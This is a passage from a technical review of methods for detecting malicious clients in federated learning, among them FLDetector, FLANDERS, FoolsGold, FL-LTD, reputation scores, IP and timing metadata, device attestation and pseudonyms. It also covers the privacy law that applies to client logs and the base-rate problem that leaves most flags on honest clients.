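FLDetector's developers tested it on three benchmark datasets and reported accurate detection under several model poisoning attacks. However, the later paper *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that in many cases FLDetector could not detect malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to non-IID data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* reports that existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together. Both papers propose competing methods, which gives the researchers some incentive to find fault, but non-IID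 data is a plausible cause because FLDetector uses one curvature estimate for every client.

### Forecasting all the clients together

FLANDERS, which Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, introduced, makes one forecast for the whole federation. The server arranges the models from round $t$ in a matrix $\Theta_t$ with a row for each weight and a column for each client. The sequence of matrices is a time series, and FLANDERS assumes that each matrix depends on the one before:

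$$\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B + E_t$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the weights influence each other, $B$ describes how the clients' models are related, and $E_t$ is random noise. The server estimates $A$ and $B$ by holding one fixed while it solves for the other, then swapping them, and it repeats this 100 times. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of weights, so the server tracks a random sample of 500 weights.

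Each client's anomaly score is the squared distance between its actual column and the forecast:

$$s_c^{t} = \lVert \theta_c^{t} - \hat\theta_c^{t} \rVert^2$$

The server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores and discards the rest. Before it refits the forecasting model, it replaces the discarded columns with the same clients' earlier models or with the global model. Without this step, a persistent attacker would soon become predictable, because a client's successive poisoned models tend to be alike. In the first round, the server has no earlier models to forecast from, so it has to rely on robust aggregation.

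The method assumes that honest models are more predictable than poisoned ones. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this on a very small sample, comparing one honest client with one malicious client over 50 rounds on MNIST. Consecutive models from the honest client shared more information than those from the malicious client under all four attacks they tried, and the differences were statistically significant.

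There is also reason to doubt that the forecasts capture much about training. With 500 weights and 100 clients, $A$ and $B$ have 260,000 entries in total, which the server estimates from at most 100,000 values from two past rounds. FLANDERS may work mainly because a tampered model lies far from the same client's previous one. It needs few weights to detect this difference. In a later version of the work, *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues found that detection remained perfect with a sample of only 100 weights.

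The main experiments used four image datasets with non-IID data, and all 100 clients took part in each of the 50 rounds. The attacks were random noise, Little is Enough, Min-Max, and OPT, an optimisation attack that pushes the average as far as possible from its honest value. The table gives precision, the share of flagged clients that were malicious, over the 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Recall, the share of malicious clients that were flagged, was identical to precision.

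| Malicious clients | Random guessing | FLDetector | FLANDERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 1.00 in 13 tests; 0.13, 0.13 and 0.58 in the others |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.80 | 1.00 |

This report added the random-guessing column. When 80 of 100 clients are malicious, flagging 80 at random gives a precision of about 0.80, and FLDetector did no better than chance at any level. The three weak results for FLANDERS were all against OPT. On two datasets FLANDERS did worse than chance, so the poisoned models must often have been closer to the forecast than the honest ones were.

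However, two features of the test favour FLANDERS. First, the researchers drew a new set of malicious clients in every round, while FLDetector averaged its scores over 20 rounds. When 20% of clients were malicious, a typical client was malicious in four of those rounds and honest in 16, so the scores had little chance of separating malicious clients from honest ones. Gabrielli and colleagues defend the design by arguing that an attacker can compromise an honest client at any time. That is true, but such a client would probably remain compromised for more than one round.

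Second, both detectors received the exact number of clients to keep, which no real server would know. This is why their precision and recall are equal. Gabrielli and colleagues present not needing this number as an advantage of FLANDERS and suggest using a score threshold instead, but the reported detection results don't test such a threshold. When there are no attackers, the same rule keeps every client, so the attack-free runs cannot measure a false positive rate.

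With those caveats, adding FLANDERS to plain averaging raised accuracy on MNIST from 11–21% to 75–84% when 80% of clients were malicious.

An attacker who knows how FLANDERS works can exploit it to lower the global model's accuracy. In a test with 20 clients, five malicious clients fitted the same forecasting model as the server and sent the forecast values as their own weights. When they knew which weights the server was tracking, accuracy on MNIST was 65% with FLANDERS and 78% without it. On CIFAR-10, it was 10% with FLANDERS, no better than guessing, and 25% without it. The researchers suspect that the filter kept the attackers, whose models matched the forecast perfectly, and removed honest clients. When the attackers had to guess which weights the server was tracking, FLANDERS lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

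### Clients whose updates are too alike

While FLDetector and FLANDERS look for inconsistent clients, FoolsGold looks for clients that agree too closely. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold after showing how few malicious clients an attack needs. In the experiment, ten honest clients each held all the images of a different digit. One malicious client that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two such clients raised the figure to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only honest client that had any 1s.

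FoolsGold adds up all the updates from each client and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals:

$$cs_{ij} = \cos\Big(\sum_{t}\Delta_{i,t},\ \sum_{t}\Delta_{j,t}\Big)$$

where $\Delta_{i,t}$ is client $i$'s update in round $t$. An honest client may resemble the Sybils by accident, so the server applies a correction that the paper calls pardoning. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to anyone. If $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, the server multiplies $cs_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when it scores client $i$. Each client's provisional weight is then

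$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij}$$

The server divides these weights by the largest one, so that at least one client keeps its full influence. It then replaces each rescaled weight $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$ and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a client whose rescaled weight is below about 0.38 gets no weight, and one whose rescaled weight is above about 0.62 gets full weight.

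Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.30 to an honest client. Pardoning reduces the honest client's similarity from 0.30 to about 0.09, which gives it a provisional weight of 0.91, while each Sybil gets 0.05. After the last two steps the honest client has a weight of 1 and the Sybils have 0.

Suppose two honest hospitals treat similar patients and their updates have a similarity of 0.70, while no other pair of clients has a similarity above 0.10. The hospitals' provisional weights are 0.30, or 0.33 after division by the largest weight, and FoolsGold excludes both. Pardoning doesn't help because both have the same maximum similarity. The method relies on honest clients being diverse, so non-IID data helps it, although such data causes trouble for most detectors.

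Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews, with each class of data held entirely by one honest client. It stopped most of the attacks, including one with 990 Sybils and ten honest clients. They then varied how much the clients' data overlapped in the digit and face tests, and the attack success rate stayed below 1% even when all clients drew on the same classes, apparently because random batches kept honest updates different enough from each other. But a low attack success rate doesn't rule out false positives, and FoolsGold penalised an honest client in one of the network traffic tests.

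These main tests compared only the current round's updates. A separate test of accumulated updates used five Sybils that mixed honest samples into their data and trained on one sample at a time, which made their updates very noisy. Using the accumulated updates stopped the attack, which succeeded without them. A history is therefore most useful when Sybils vary their updates.

Sybils can also add noise that cancels out when their updates are summed. If both want to send (1, 0), one can send (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). The cosine similarity of these updates is −0.8, but their sum is still (2, 0). FoolsGold counters this by comparing only the weights that matter most to the model's output, where such noise would spoil the attack. On MNIST this worked when the server used fewer than 10% of the weights, but at 1%, honest clients began to look like colluders and accuracy fell.

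An attacker can also track how similar its Sybils' updates are and send poisoned updates only when that similarity is low. Fung and colleagues found that this can defeat FoolsGold, but at the strictest similarity limit they discuss, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client that opposed it. A single attacker can evade FoolsGold without this tactic because it has no other Sybils whose updates resemble its own. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a method that catches lone outliers.

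### Watching the loss

Bhaskar and colleagues' FL-LTD, from January 2026, follows a single number for each client. The number is the training loss, which measures the model's error on the client's own data and normally falls as training proceeds. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, compute the relative change from one round to the next:

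$$\Delta_i^{t} = \frac{\lvert \ell_i^{t} - \ell_i^{t-1} \rvert}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

where $\ell_i^t$ is client $i$'s loss and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client whose loss hardly changes while still high, which may mean that the client isn't really training. Flagged clients stay in the federation with a reduced weight.

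The client computes and reports the loss, and the server cannot check it without the client's data, so a dishonest client can misreport it. If its last report was 0.80, it can send a poisoned update with a reported loss of 0.72, a plausible fall of 10%, and FL-LTD will not flag it. An honest client with a malicious data supplier might also go undetected, because its loss on the poisoned samples could fall just as smoothly.

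The experiment doesn't test either case. It ran for 20 rounds on MNIST with five clients, one of which manipulated its reported loss. Final accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with plain averaging. This difference is hard to interpret because plain averaging ignores the reported loss, so a false report alone could not have harmed the model. Either the malicious client also sent bad updates, which the paper doesn't describe, or something else caused the difference. Bhaskar and colleagues don't compare FL-LTD with any other defence or report a false positive rate. The result shows at most that FL-LTD can catch a conspicuous attacker.

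### Reputation, memory and recovery

A server can also condense a client's record into a reputation score, which rises after normal rounds and falls after suspicious ones. The server uses the score to weight the client's updates. A score requires much less storage than a full set of past updates, but it is only as reliable as the check used to judge each round, so an attacker whose updates always pass will earn a high score.

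The server also has to decide how quickly to discount a client's past results. Suppose it scores each update 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, and calculates the client's new reputation as 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest score. It trusts every client with a reputation above 0.5. A client that starts with a perfect reputation of 1 still has 0.53 after failing six rounds in a row. If it attacks every third round and the server detects every attack, its reputation settles between 0.63 and 0.70, so the server never stops trusting it.

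With a shorter memory, a client's reputation falls faster after suspicious updates but also recovers faster. The usual compromise is to lower reputation quickly and restore it slowly. FL-LTD does this with a counter that jumps to a fixed value $M$ when the server flags a client and drops by one in each clean round. The client has a reduced weight until the counter reaches zero. If $M$ is 3, one flag reduces its weight in that round and the next two. An honest hospital receives the same penalty if its loss jumps because it has installed a new scanner.

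FLANDERS, by contrast, lets a client back in as soon as its model matches the forecast again. This helps honest clients that were wrongly excluded, but an attacker that alternates between honest and malicious updates loses only the rounds in which the server catches it. FLDetector reacts more slowly because it uses a 20-round average. A client that turns malicious after a long honest period starts with a good average, and one that stops attacking keeps a bad average for a while.

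### How often a client comes back

All these histories require a stable identifier for each client, and each client must take part in enough rounds to show a pattern. The table compares a server that randomly samples 100 of 1,000,000 devices each round with a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

| | 1,000,000 devices | 10 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given client takes part in a round | 0.01% | 100% |
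| Average interval between appearances | 10,000 rounds | 1 round |
| Expected appearances in 1,000 rounds | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of appearing at least twice in 1,000 rounds | 0.5% | 100% |
| Average number of clients in a round who were also in the previous one | 0.01 | 10 |

Among the devices, the server would select the same client in two consecutive rounds about once every 100 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, only 26% of devices would be selected at least twice. Real selection is less even, since some phones are idle and charging more often than others, but it would have to be extremely uneven for FLDetector to fill a 20-round window.

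Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When a client has no recent history, FLANDERS falls back on single-round scoring, using the distance between the client's model and the current global model. They also tested partial participation with ten clients, two of them malicious. Accuracy on MNIST was 92% with all ten clients in each round, 83% with five and 75% with two. Some of this drop may be due to the smaller number of honest updates. Even with two clients per round, each client was 2,000 times as likely to take part in a given round as one of the million devices.

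FoolsGold has a related difficulty because it cannot handle a Sybil that is alone in a round. An attacker with 1,000 of the million identities would have one in a round about every ten rounds, and two or more in the same round only about once in 200, so each Sybil would usually be alone. The server could store the updates of past clients and compare new ones with those, but after 1,000 rounds it would have records for about 95,000 devices. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points to two drawbacks, the memory needed for stored models and a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of clients.

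Keeping records also reduces clients' privacy. In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that reliability scores require the server to link updates to identities, which makes it easier to infer private facts about a client. Linking updates to identities also rules out secure shuffling, which hides which client sent which update. Pseudonyms and identity checks affect how far the server can link updates to clients and how easily an attacker with a bad record can return under a new name.

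Li and colleagues propose a method that uses past updates without tracking which client sent them. In each round the server sorts the updates into two clusters, keeps only the larger one if the two are sufficiently different, and takes the median of the remaining updates. It then compares this median with a running average of the combined updates from past rounds. The server takes a normal step if the two point in similar directions, a smaller step as they diverge, and no step if their cosine similarity is zero or less. This can limit the damage from a round in which most of the selected clients are malicious, even if the server has never seen any of them before. The server cannot bar an attacker from later rounds because it has no record of who was responsible, but barring one would help little among a million devices, where the same attacker would return only about once in 10,000 rounds.

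## IP addresses, user identifiers and other communication metadata

A server can build a history only for clients it recognises, and it recognises them by metadata sent with each update, such as an IP address, an identifier, the time of arrival and sometimes a certificate from the device's hardware. This metadata may also expose false clients (Sybils) directly. An attacker who runs 40 Sybils needs 40 identities, and creating them in bulk can leave a pattern regardless of what the updates contain.

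Without identity checks, an attacker can easily create false clients. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) explains that taking over real phones requires getting past anti-malware software or buying access to infected devices, whereas a single computer can run many emulated Android phones. The paper's false clients had no training data and pulled the global model towards a bad one in every round. On a dataset of purchases, adding 10% false clients cut accuracy by 32%, even though the server used the trimmed mean, a robust rule that drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging.

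### IP addresses

The server sees the public IP address of each connection and can usually look up the network operator and a rough location. Many clients at one address may be emulators on one machine. It is also suspicious if a client that claims to be a phone connects from a data centre, or if a hospital's account suddenly connects from another country. But the IP address looks normal when a poisoned update comes from an ordinary home connection, or from an honest hospital whose supplier has tampered with its scans.

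Accepting only one update per IP address in each round excludes honest clients that share an address. Sharing is common because mobile carriers have fewer IPv4 addresses than subscribers and put many phones behind each one. An attacker can get around the limit by renting proxies, which forward traffic and give each false client its own address. If 40 honest phones each return 0.60 for a weight and 40 false clients each return 0.10, counting them all equally gives an average of 0.35.

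| Rule and addresses | Honest updates accepted | False updates accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40 | 40 | 0.35 |
| One per address; each honest phone has its own, the attacker has one | 40 | 1 | 0.59 |
| One per address; honest phones share one carrier address, the attacker has 40 proxies | 1 | 40 | 0.11 |

In the last case the rule blocks none of the false clients and 39 of the 40 honest phones, a false positive rate of 97.5%. The attacker's share of the accepted updates rises from 50% to 98%, so taking the median afterwards would not help. A looser limit of ten per address still lets in four times as many false clients as honest ones.

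Under IPv6, a single home connection typically has at least 2⁶⁴ addresses, so an attacker can use a new one for every false client unless the server counts clients by network prefix. In a federation of phones, an unusual address is therefore a reason to check a client further, but rarely enough to exclude it.

### Account identifiers and timing

A server may also log an account name, an identifier for the device or the installed app, or a client certificate. These could reveal 500 accounts created within an hour, several accounts on one device, or one account active in two places at once. They limit Sybils more when new identities are harder to obtain. An attacker can get thousands of identities if each requires only an email address, but can't easily invent a hospital that has signed a contract with the other members. Either way, a genuine account with poisoned data passes the check.

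Arrival times might expose 40 emulators that one script started together, even before the server has the updates that FoolsGold needs to compare. But honest phones can also check in together. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, in which a phone trains only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. Phones in one time zone therefore tend to become available together at night. The server also suggests when each phone should reconnect, and in a small federation it schedules them to reconnect together so that enough are present for a round, which may itself cause a burst of simultaneous check-ins.

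Response time, the gap between sending out the model and receiving the update, could help detect overstated sample counts. If a phone needs 20 seconds to train on 100 samples, a similar phone that claims 600 and replies after two seconds has probably not trained on them. However, an attacker can evade this check by waiting before replying, and a slow reply may just mean an old phone. Timing does not reveal label flipping, because training on wrong labels takes as long as training on correct ones.

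### Mini-FL and the missing tests

The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* cites only Mini-FL as evidence that communication metadata can expose anomalous clients. Two of the survey's authors helped develop this method. Li, Sani and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Enhancing Federated Learning Robustness Through clustering Non-IID Features*, and Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Enhancing federated learning robustness in adversarial environment through clustering Non-IID features*.

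The server collects the updates from a few rounds and arranges them by IP address, time and user ID. It groups them by each feature separately using k-means, which divides points into a set number of groups around their averages. It keeps the feature that gives the tightest groups and fixes the boundaries, for example which addresses belong to which group. In every later round, it sorts the updates into these groups, applies a robust rule such as the median within each group, and averages the results in proportion to group size. Honest updates within a group should resemble each other, so a poisoned update should stand out more.

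The tests used 20 clients, five of them malicious. In the most extreme non-IID setting on MNIST, the clients formed five groups, each holding only two of the ten digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the attacks. "Local model poisoning" estimates the direction honest clients are moving the model and pushes the model the other way, while "partial drop" overwrites most of an update with a fixed value.

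| Method | No attack | Local model poisoning | Partial drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 88.9 | 78.6 | 61.7 |
| Median | 53.6 | 2.9 | 53.7 |
| Mini-FL with median | 90.3 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.9 | 64.5 | 61.5 |
| Mini-FL with trimmed mean | 90.4 | 87.3 | 62.3 |

The median performs badly even without an attack because it discards information that only one group has, and grouping fixes this. The trimmed mean still failed against partial drop. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rule keeping 80% of updates. In the two largest groups, two of the five clients were malicious.

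These are large gains, but Mini-FL uses a client's address only to decide which updates the server compares with each other. The robust rule then works on the updates alone, so Mini-FL does not detect anomalies from metadata such as address or timing. The survey also lists Mini-FL under robust aggregation.

The experiments also contained no real metadata. The researchers gave each group its own range of IP addresses and its own two digits, so a client's address perfectly predicted which digits it held. They also ran a case study on Boston house prices, using a house's distance from employment centres in place of the address. Four of the six groups in that study had only one client. The median of a single update is the update itself, so taking the median would not have filtered out a malicious client's update in those groups.

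The researchers also distributed the five attackers so that they were a minority in every group, and this choice matters more for security. If all five instead connected through the same proxy and the server grouped clients by address, they would fall into the same group wherever the boundaries lay. Each group has three honest clients, so the attackers would outnumber them five to three and control the group's median. That group would contain eight of the 20 clients and supply 40% of the final average. A single median over all 20 clients would have 15 honest values against five. Li and colleagues assume that attackers do not know the grouping rule, but this attack works without that knowledge.

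There appear to be very few published tests of detectors that flag federated clients from addresses, identifiers or timestamps alone. Among the nearest work, *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* tries to recognise a computer's model from how long it takes to execute operations, using data from 55 Raspberry Pis of four models. A server might use such a fingerprint to notice that 40 supposed phones are all the same kind of machine, but this would not by itself show that the clients are poisoners. Without direct tests, nobody can say what share of honest clients a metadata detector would flag.

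### Device attestation

Device attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement about the device and its software, can provide stronger evidence than an IP address. Android has supported this for cryptographic keys since version 7.0, according to Google's *Key and ID attestation*. The phone creates a key in its secure hardware and returns a chain of certificates. As Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains, the server should trust the statement only if every certificate in the chain is valid and the chain ends at Google's root key.

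Google adopted attestation for federated learning because it wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it couldn't require users to log in. Bonawitz and colleagues used attestation to admit only genuine devices and apps. This blocks the cheapest attack, which is to run many emulated phones on one computer. They expected only some protection against compromised phones, and left open the problem of content farms, where someone uses many genuine, unmodified phones to steer the model.

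Android developers can now obtain such evidence through the Play Integrity API, a Google service that returns a verdict on a device. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels, all of which have required hardware-backed evidence on those devices since May 2025:

| Verdict | What it indicates | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The check took place on a physical Android device | The owner may have modified the system, or the phone may be a proxy for a virtual one |
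| Device | A certified device with a locked bootloader and the manufacturer's system | The system may lack recent security updates |
| Strong | The same, with security updates from the last year | The owner may still supply poisoned data |

At the basic level, an attacker might use one real phone to obtain verdicts for a set of emulators. Google can change a device's verdict when it sees excessive activity, which should make this harder. Google estimated that requiring recent updates for the strong level would reduce the number of strong verdicts by about 14.5%, so a server that required strong verdicts would turn away many honest people with older phones. If those people also type or photograph different things from other users, the model would work less well for them.

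Even a perfect verdict covers only the software, not the data. Someone with a genuine phone can type poisoned phrases into the genuine keyboard, and the app will train on them correctly. A verdict on the app also does not prove that the app computed a particular update. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, a review by Google researchers, call verifying the code on devices "possible but difficult" and present mutual attestation between clients and servers as a goal for 2025 onwards. Two research proposals seek stronger guarantees. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* (2024) uses proofs that a device executed the expected code, and *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) uses remote attestation.

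In much of the recent industrial work, the server attests to the client instead of the client attesting to the server. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes Meta's system for collecting statistics from phones, in which each device checks that the server runs approved code in a trusted execution environment before sending anything. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), the server likewise proves to the device how it will use the data. This protects clients from the server but does not screen out bad clients.

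Clients have reason to want such protection because the operator can create Sybils too. Daly and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could inject crafted messages into secure aggregation to extract one person's information. They suggest that clients and servers prove their identities through certificate authorities, ideally independent ones. An operator that alone decided which clients were genuine could certify as many false ones as it liked.

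### Pseudonyms that last for one training run

A server can check clients' identities without learning their names. *FedTrident*, published by Liu and Papadimitratos in March 2026, is a defence for cars that jointly learn to classify road surfaces from camera images. An attacker might relabel uneven roads as smooth so that other cars fail to slow down. Each vehicle registers with an authority that issues pseudonym certificates valid for minutes to hours. The server can link a vehicle's updates from round to round within one training run, but it cannot tell whether the same vehicle took part in different runs. If a vehicle misbehaves, its pseudonym can be traced back to it and revoked.

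The detection itself uses only the updates. For each output node, the server computes a score by adding up how much the clients changed the weights, and raises it if they changed them in conflicting directions. It treats the two nodes with the highest scores as the class under attack and the class the attacker wants predicted instead. It then sorts the clients into two clusters by their changes at these nodes and discards the denser cluster, on the grounds that attackers with the same goal produce similar updates. GShield instead treats the denser cluster as honest, so which cluster to trust evidently depends on how much honest clients differ.

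The pseudonyms make the next steps possible. The server gives each vehicle a reputation score, or rating, based on whether its updates land in the discarded cluster. If the rating reaches a minimum, the server excludes the vehicle and subtracts its accumulated past contributions from the global model:

$$\omega^t \leftarrow \omega^t - \frac{1}{M}\,\Delta\omega_{k,\text{sum}}^t$$

where $\omega^t$ is the global model in round $t$, $M$ is the number of vehicles per round and $\Delta\omega_{k,\text{sum}}^t$ is the sum of the changes that the server had accepted from vehicle $k$. Ratings that move gradually are important here because sorting into two clusters will usually produce a discarded group even when every vehicle is honest.

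Liu and Papadimitratos tested FedTrident with six neural networks that classify friction, surface material and unevenness. Compared with the best of eight other methods, it raised recall on the attacked class by 9.49% on average and lowered the attack success rate by 4.47%. These figures reflect the detection, rating and repair of the model, not how well the pseudonyms protect drivers.

Because runs are unlinkable, an excluded vehicle can also join the next run under a new pseudonym with a fresh rating, unless the authority revokes its credentials. If a run outlasts a certificate, someone has to link the vehicle's old pseudonym to its new one. Registration only makes extra identities harder to get. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that attackers may hold valid credentials but make up less than half of the vehicles.

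### What metadata reveals about people

Keeping a client's address in a log threatens privacy much more than receiving it in order to reply. Li and colleagues argue that using addresses, times and user IDs does not break clients' privacy, because every upload carries them anyway, but that justifies only receiving them. If a phone trains only while idle and charging, its upload times reveal roughly when its owner sleeps. Its addresses show when it moves from a home network to an office or a hotel. If the app is for people with diabetes, taking part can reveal that the user has the condition. Once a log connects updates to accounts, anything reconstructed from an update is about a known person.

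Attestation reveals less about the user to the server than a login would, but it gives the phone's manufacturer or platform provider new information. A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation* notes that Apple learns of each attestation event when its service is used, and that only Google can interpret Play Integrity tokens.

Outsiders with no access to the updates can also learn from the connection, even when it is encrypted. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) identifies the type of model in training from the size, direction and spacing of packets, which encryption leaves visible. *FLINT* (2026) attempts the same from 5G radio signals, with an observer who takes no part in the training. Both target the model rather than the person.

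### IP addresses and pseudonyms in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, which often includes IP addresses. Patrick Breyer sued Germany because federal websites stored visitors' addresses. In 2016, ruling under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that even an address that changes with each connection is personal data for a website operator who has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. German law seemed to offer such means, since an operator could turn to the authorities after a cyberattack. IP addresses are probably also personal data for the operator of a federated server who logs them to pursue attackers.

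Personal data can be processed for security purposes. In *Breyer* the court also held that national law could not simply disregard an operator's interest in keeping its services running, and the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest if the processing is necessary and proportionate. An address limit that blocks 39 of 40 honest phones and no attackers would be hard to defend as necessary.

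The court considered pseudonyms in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency, had sent comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court ruled that coded data are not personal data for every holder in every case, because much depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people. But the Board could identify the shareholders and creditors, so it had to tell them about the recipient when it collected their comments.

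By this reasoning, FedTrident's pseudonyms are personal data for the authority that can trace them to vehicles and, through the vehicles, to their owners. They are probably personal data for the server too if it can have a suspect's pseudonym traced. If the server has no realistic way to obtain the owners' names, the pseudonyms might not be personal data for it, unless it also keeps IP addresses that identify the same people.

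In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to amend the GDPR so that whether data counts as personal depends on who holds it. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject this change, saying it would narrow the concept of personal data. The change takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

A federation of hospitals has fewer of these problems. A hospital's IP address mostly identifies an organisation, and the members already know each other. The server can therefore log connections with little loss of privacy, although the staff accounts behind them still identify individual people.

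### Keeping less

The GDPR requires an operator to delete personal data or make it anonymous once it is no longer needed for its purpose, but sets no fixed period for keeping logs. A limit on updates per address requires keeping addresses only until the end of the round. A rating like FedTrident's requires a pseudonym for the whole run, and a permanent ban requires an identifier that is kept after the run ends.

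To enforce an address limit without storing addresses, a server can replace each one with a code computed from the address and a secret key, and then delete the key after the round. The key is needed because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so anyone could compute an unkeyed code for each one and look up the match.

Google's 2019 system held updates in memory until it had combined them, so an attacker inside the data centre could find no stored log of each device's updates, as Bonawitz and colleagues note. This also leaves FLDetector and FoolsGold without the update histories they need. Google's *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server* describes a later design that stores encrypted contributions, which only an attested aggregator can decrypt, and lets the operator set the retention period. Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire On-Device Personalization.

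Identity checks can also be separated from training. One service checks a phone's attestation and issues a single-use token, signed so that the service cannot recognise it later. The phone sends the token and its update through a relay that hides its address. The training server can verify that the update comes from an approved phone, but not which one. *On the Usage of Verifiable Credentials in Privacy-Preserving Federated Analytics* (2026) sets a similar requirement for federated statistics, that participants authenticate themselves without becoming trackable. With such a design, the server can discard a poisoned update it detects, but cannot bar the sender or warn an honest client that its data supplier is malicious.

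## Honest outliers, base rates and attackers who blend in

Barring a client or warning it about a bad data supplier makes sense only if the server's flags are usually right. Client-side detectors sometimes flag honest clients with unusual data and miss attackers whose updates look honest. Non-IID data makes both errors more likely because it spreads honest updates further apart.

The more honest clients' values vary, the further attackers can shift the average without sending anything more extreme than an honest client does. Suppose 40 honest clients and ten attackers train one weight, and the honest values average 0.60. If the honest clients hold similar data, their values might lie between 0.58 and 0.62. Attackers who stay inside that range make up a fifth of the clients, so they can lower the average by at most a fifth of 0.02, or 0.004. If the honest values range from 0.20 to 1.00, the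 same ten attackers can stay inside the range and lower the average by a fifth of 0.40, or 0.08, which is 20 times as much. A stricter limit on accepted values would reduce this shift, but it would also exclude every honest client outside it.

Robust aggregation has the same weakness. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi et al., 2025) argues that the median and the trimmed mean are vulnerable because this natural variety masks malicious updates.

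### When most flags are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if few clients are malicious. If 100 of a federation's 10,000 clients are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of attackers and has a 5% false positive rate flags 95 attackers and 495 honest clients. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged clients are malicious. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of malicious clients.

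| Malicious clients out of 10,000 | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flagged clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 0.95 | 500 | 0.2% |

Most experiments resemble the top row, so a detector can look precise in a paper and still be wrong about nearly every client it flags in a large federation. For half of its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to be about 1% with 100 attackers and about 0.1% with ten.

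Requiring two flags in a row before excluding a client helps if the detector's errors are random. In the example with 100 attackers, about 90 attackers and 25 honest clients would be flagged twice, so 78% of the excluded clients would be malicious. But the errors are often not random. A children's hospital among adult hospitals differs from the others in every round, so a detector that flags it once will probably flag it again.

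### What exclusion costs

Excluding a few honest clients usually does little harm to overall accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 images spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, and Multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to their neighbours, reached 86.2%. Bulyan, which selects updates in a similar way and then filters their individual weights, reached 81.1%. Krum, which keeps only one client's update per round, reached 46.9%.

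Excluded clients lose the most. Suppose a keyboard app's detector flags 495 honest users because they write in a regional dialect, and the model's accuracy for them drops from 80% to 50%. They are 5% of the honest users, so average accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, and the developer might attribute this drop to chance.

Few papers would reveal such a loss. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that only 4% evaluated the model for individual clients. Overall accuracy can also hide poor results on some classes. In an earlier draft of the paper, which used a version of CIFAR-10 where one class had ten times as many images as any other, overall accuracy was 68% without any attack, but the average over the ten classes was 52%.

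### Measured errors on non-IID data

Published false positive rates on non-IID data are scarce because many papers report only the model's accuracy and the attack success rate. Khan and colleagues measured them for FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones. They added slight noise to the samples or labels to make the tasks harder. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector made no mistakes. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, it flagged nobody, so it had a false positive rate of zero but missed every attacker. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates lie close together on the two easier datasets, while on FEMNIST they are far enough apart for malicious updates to go undetected among them.

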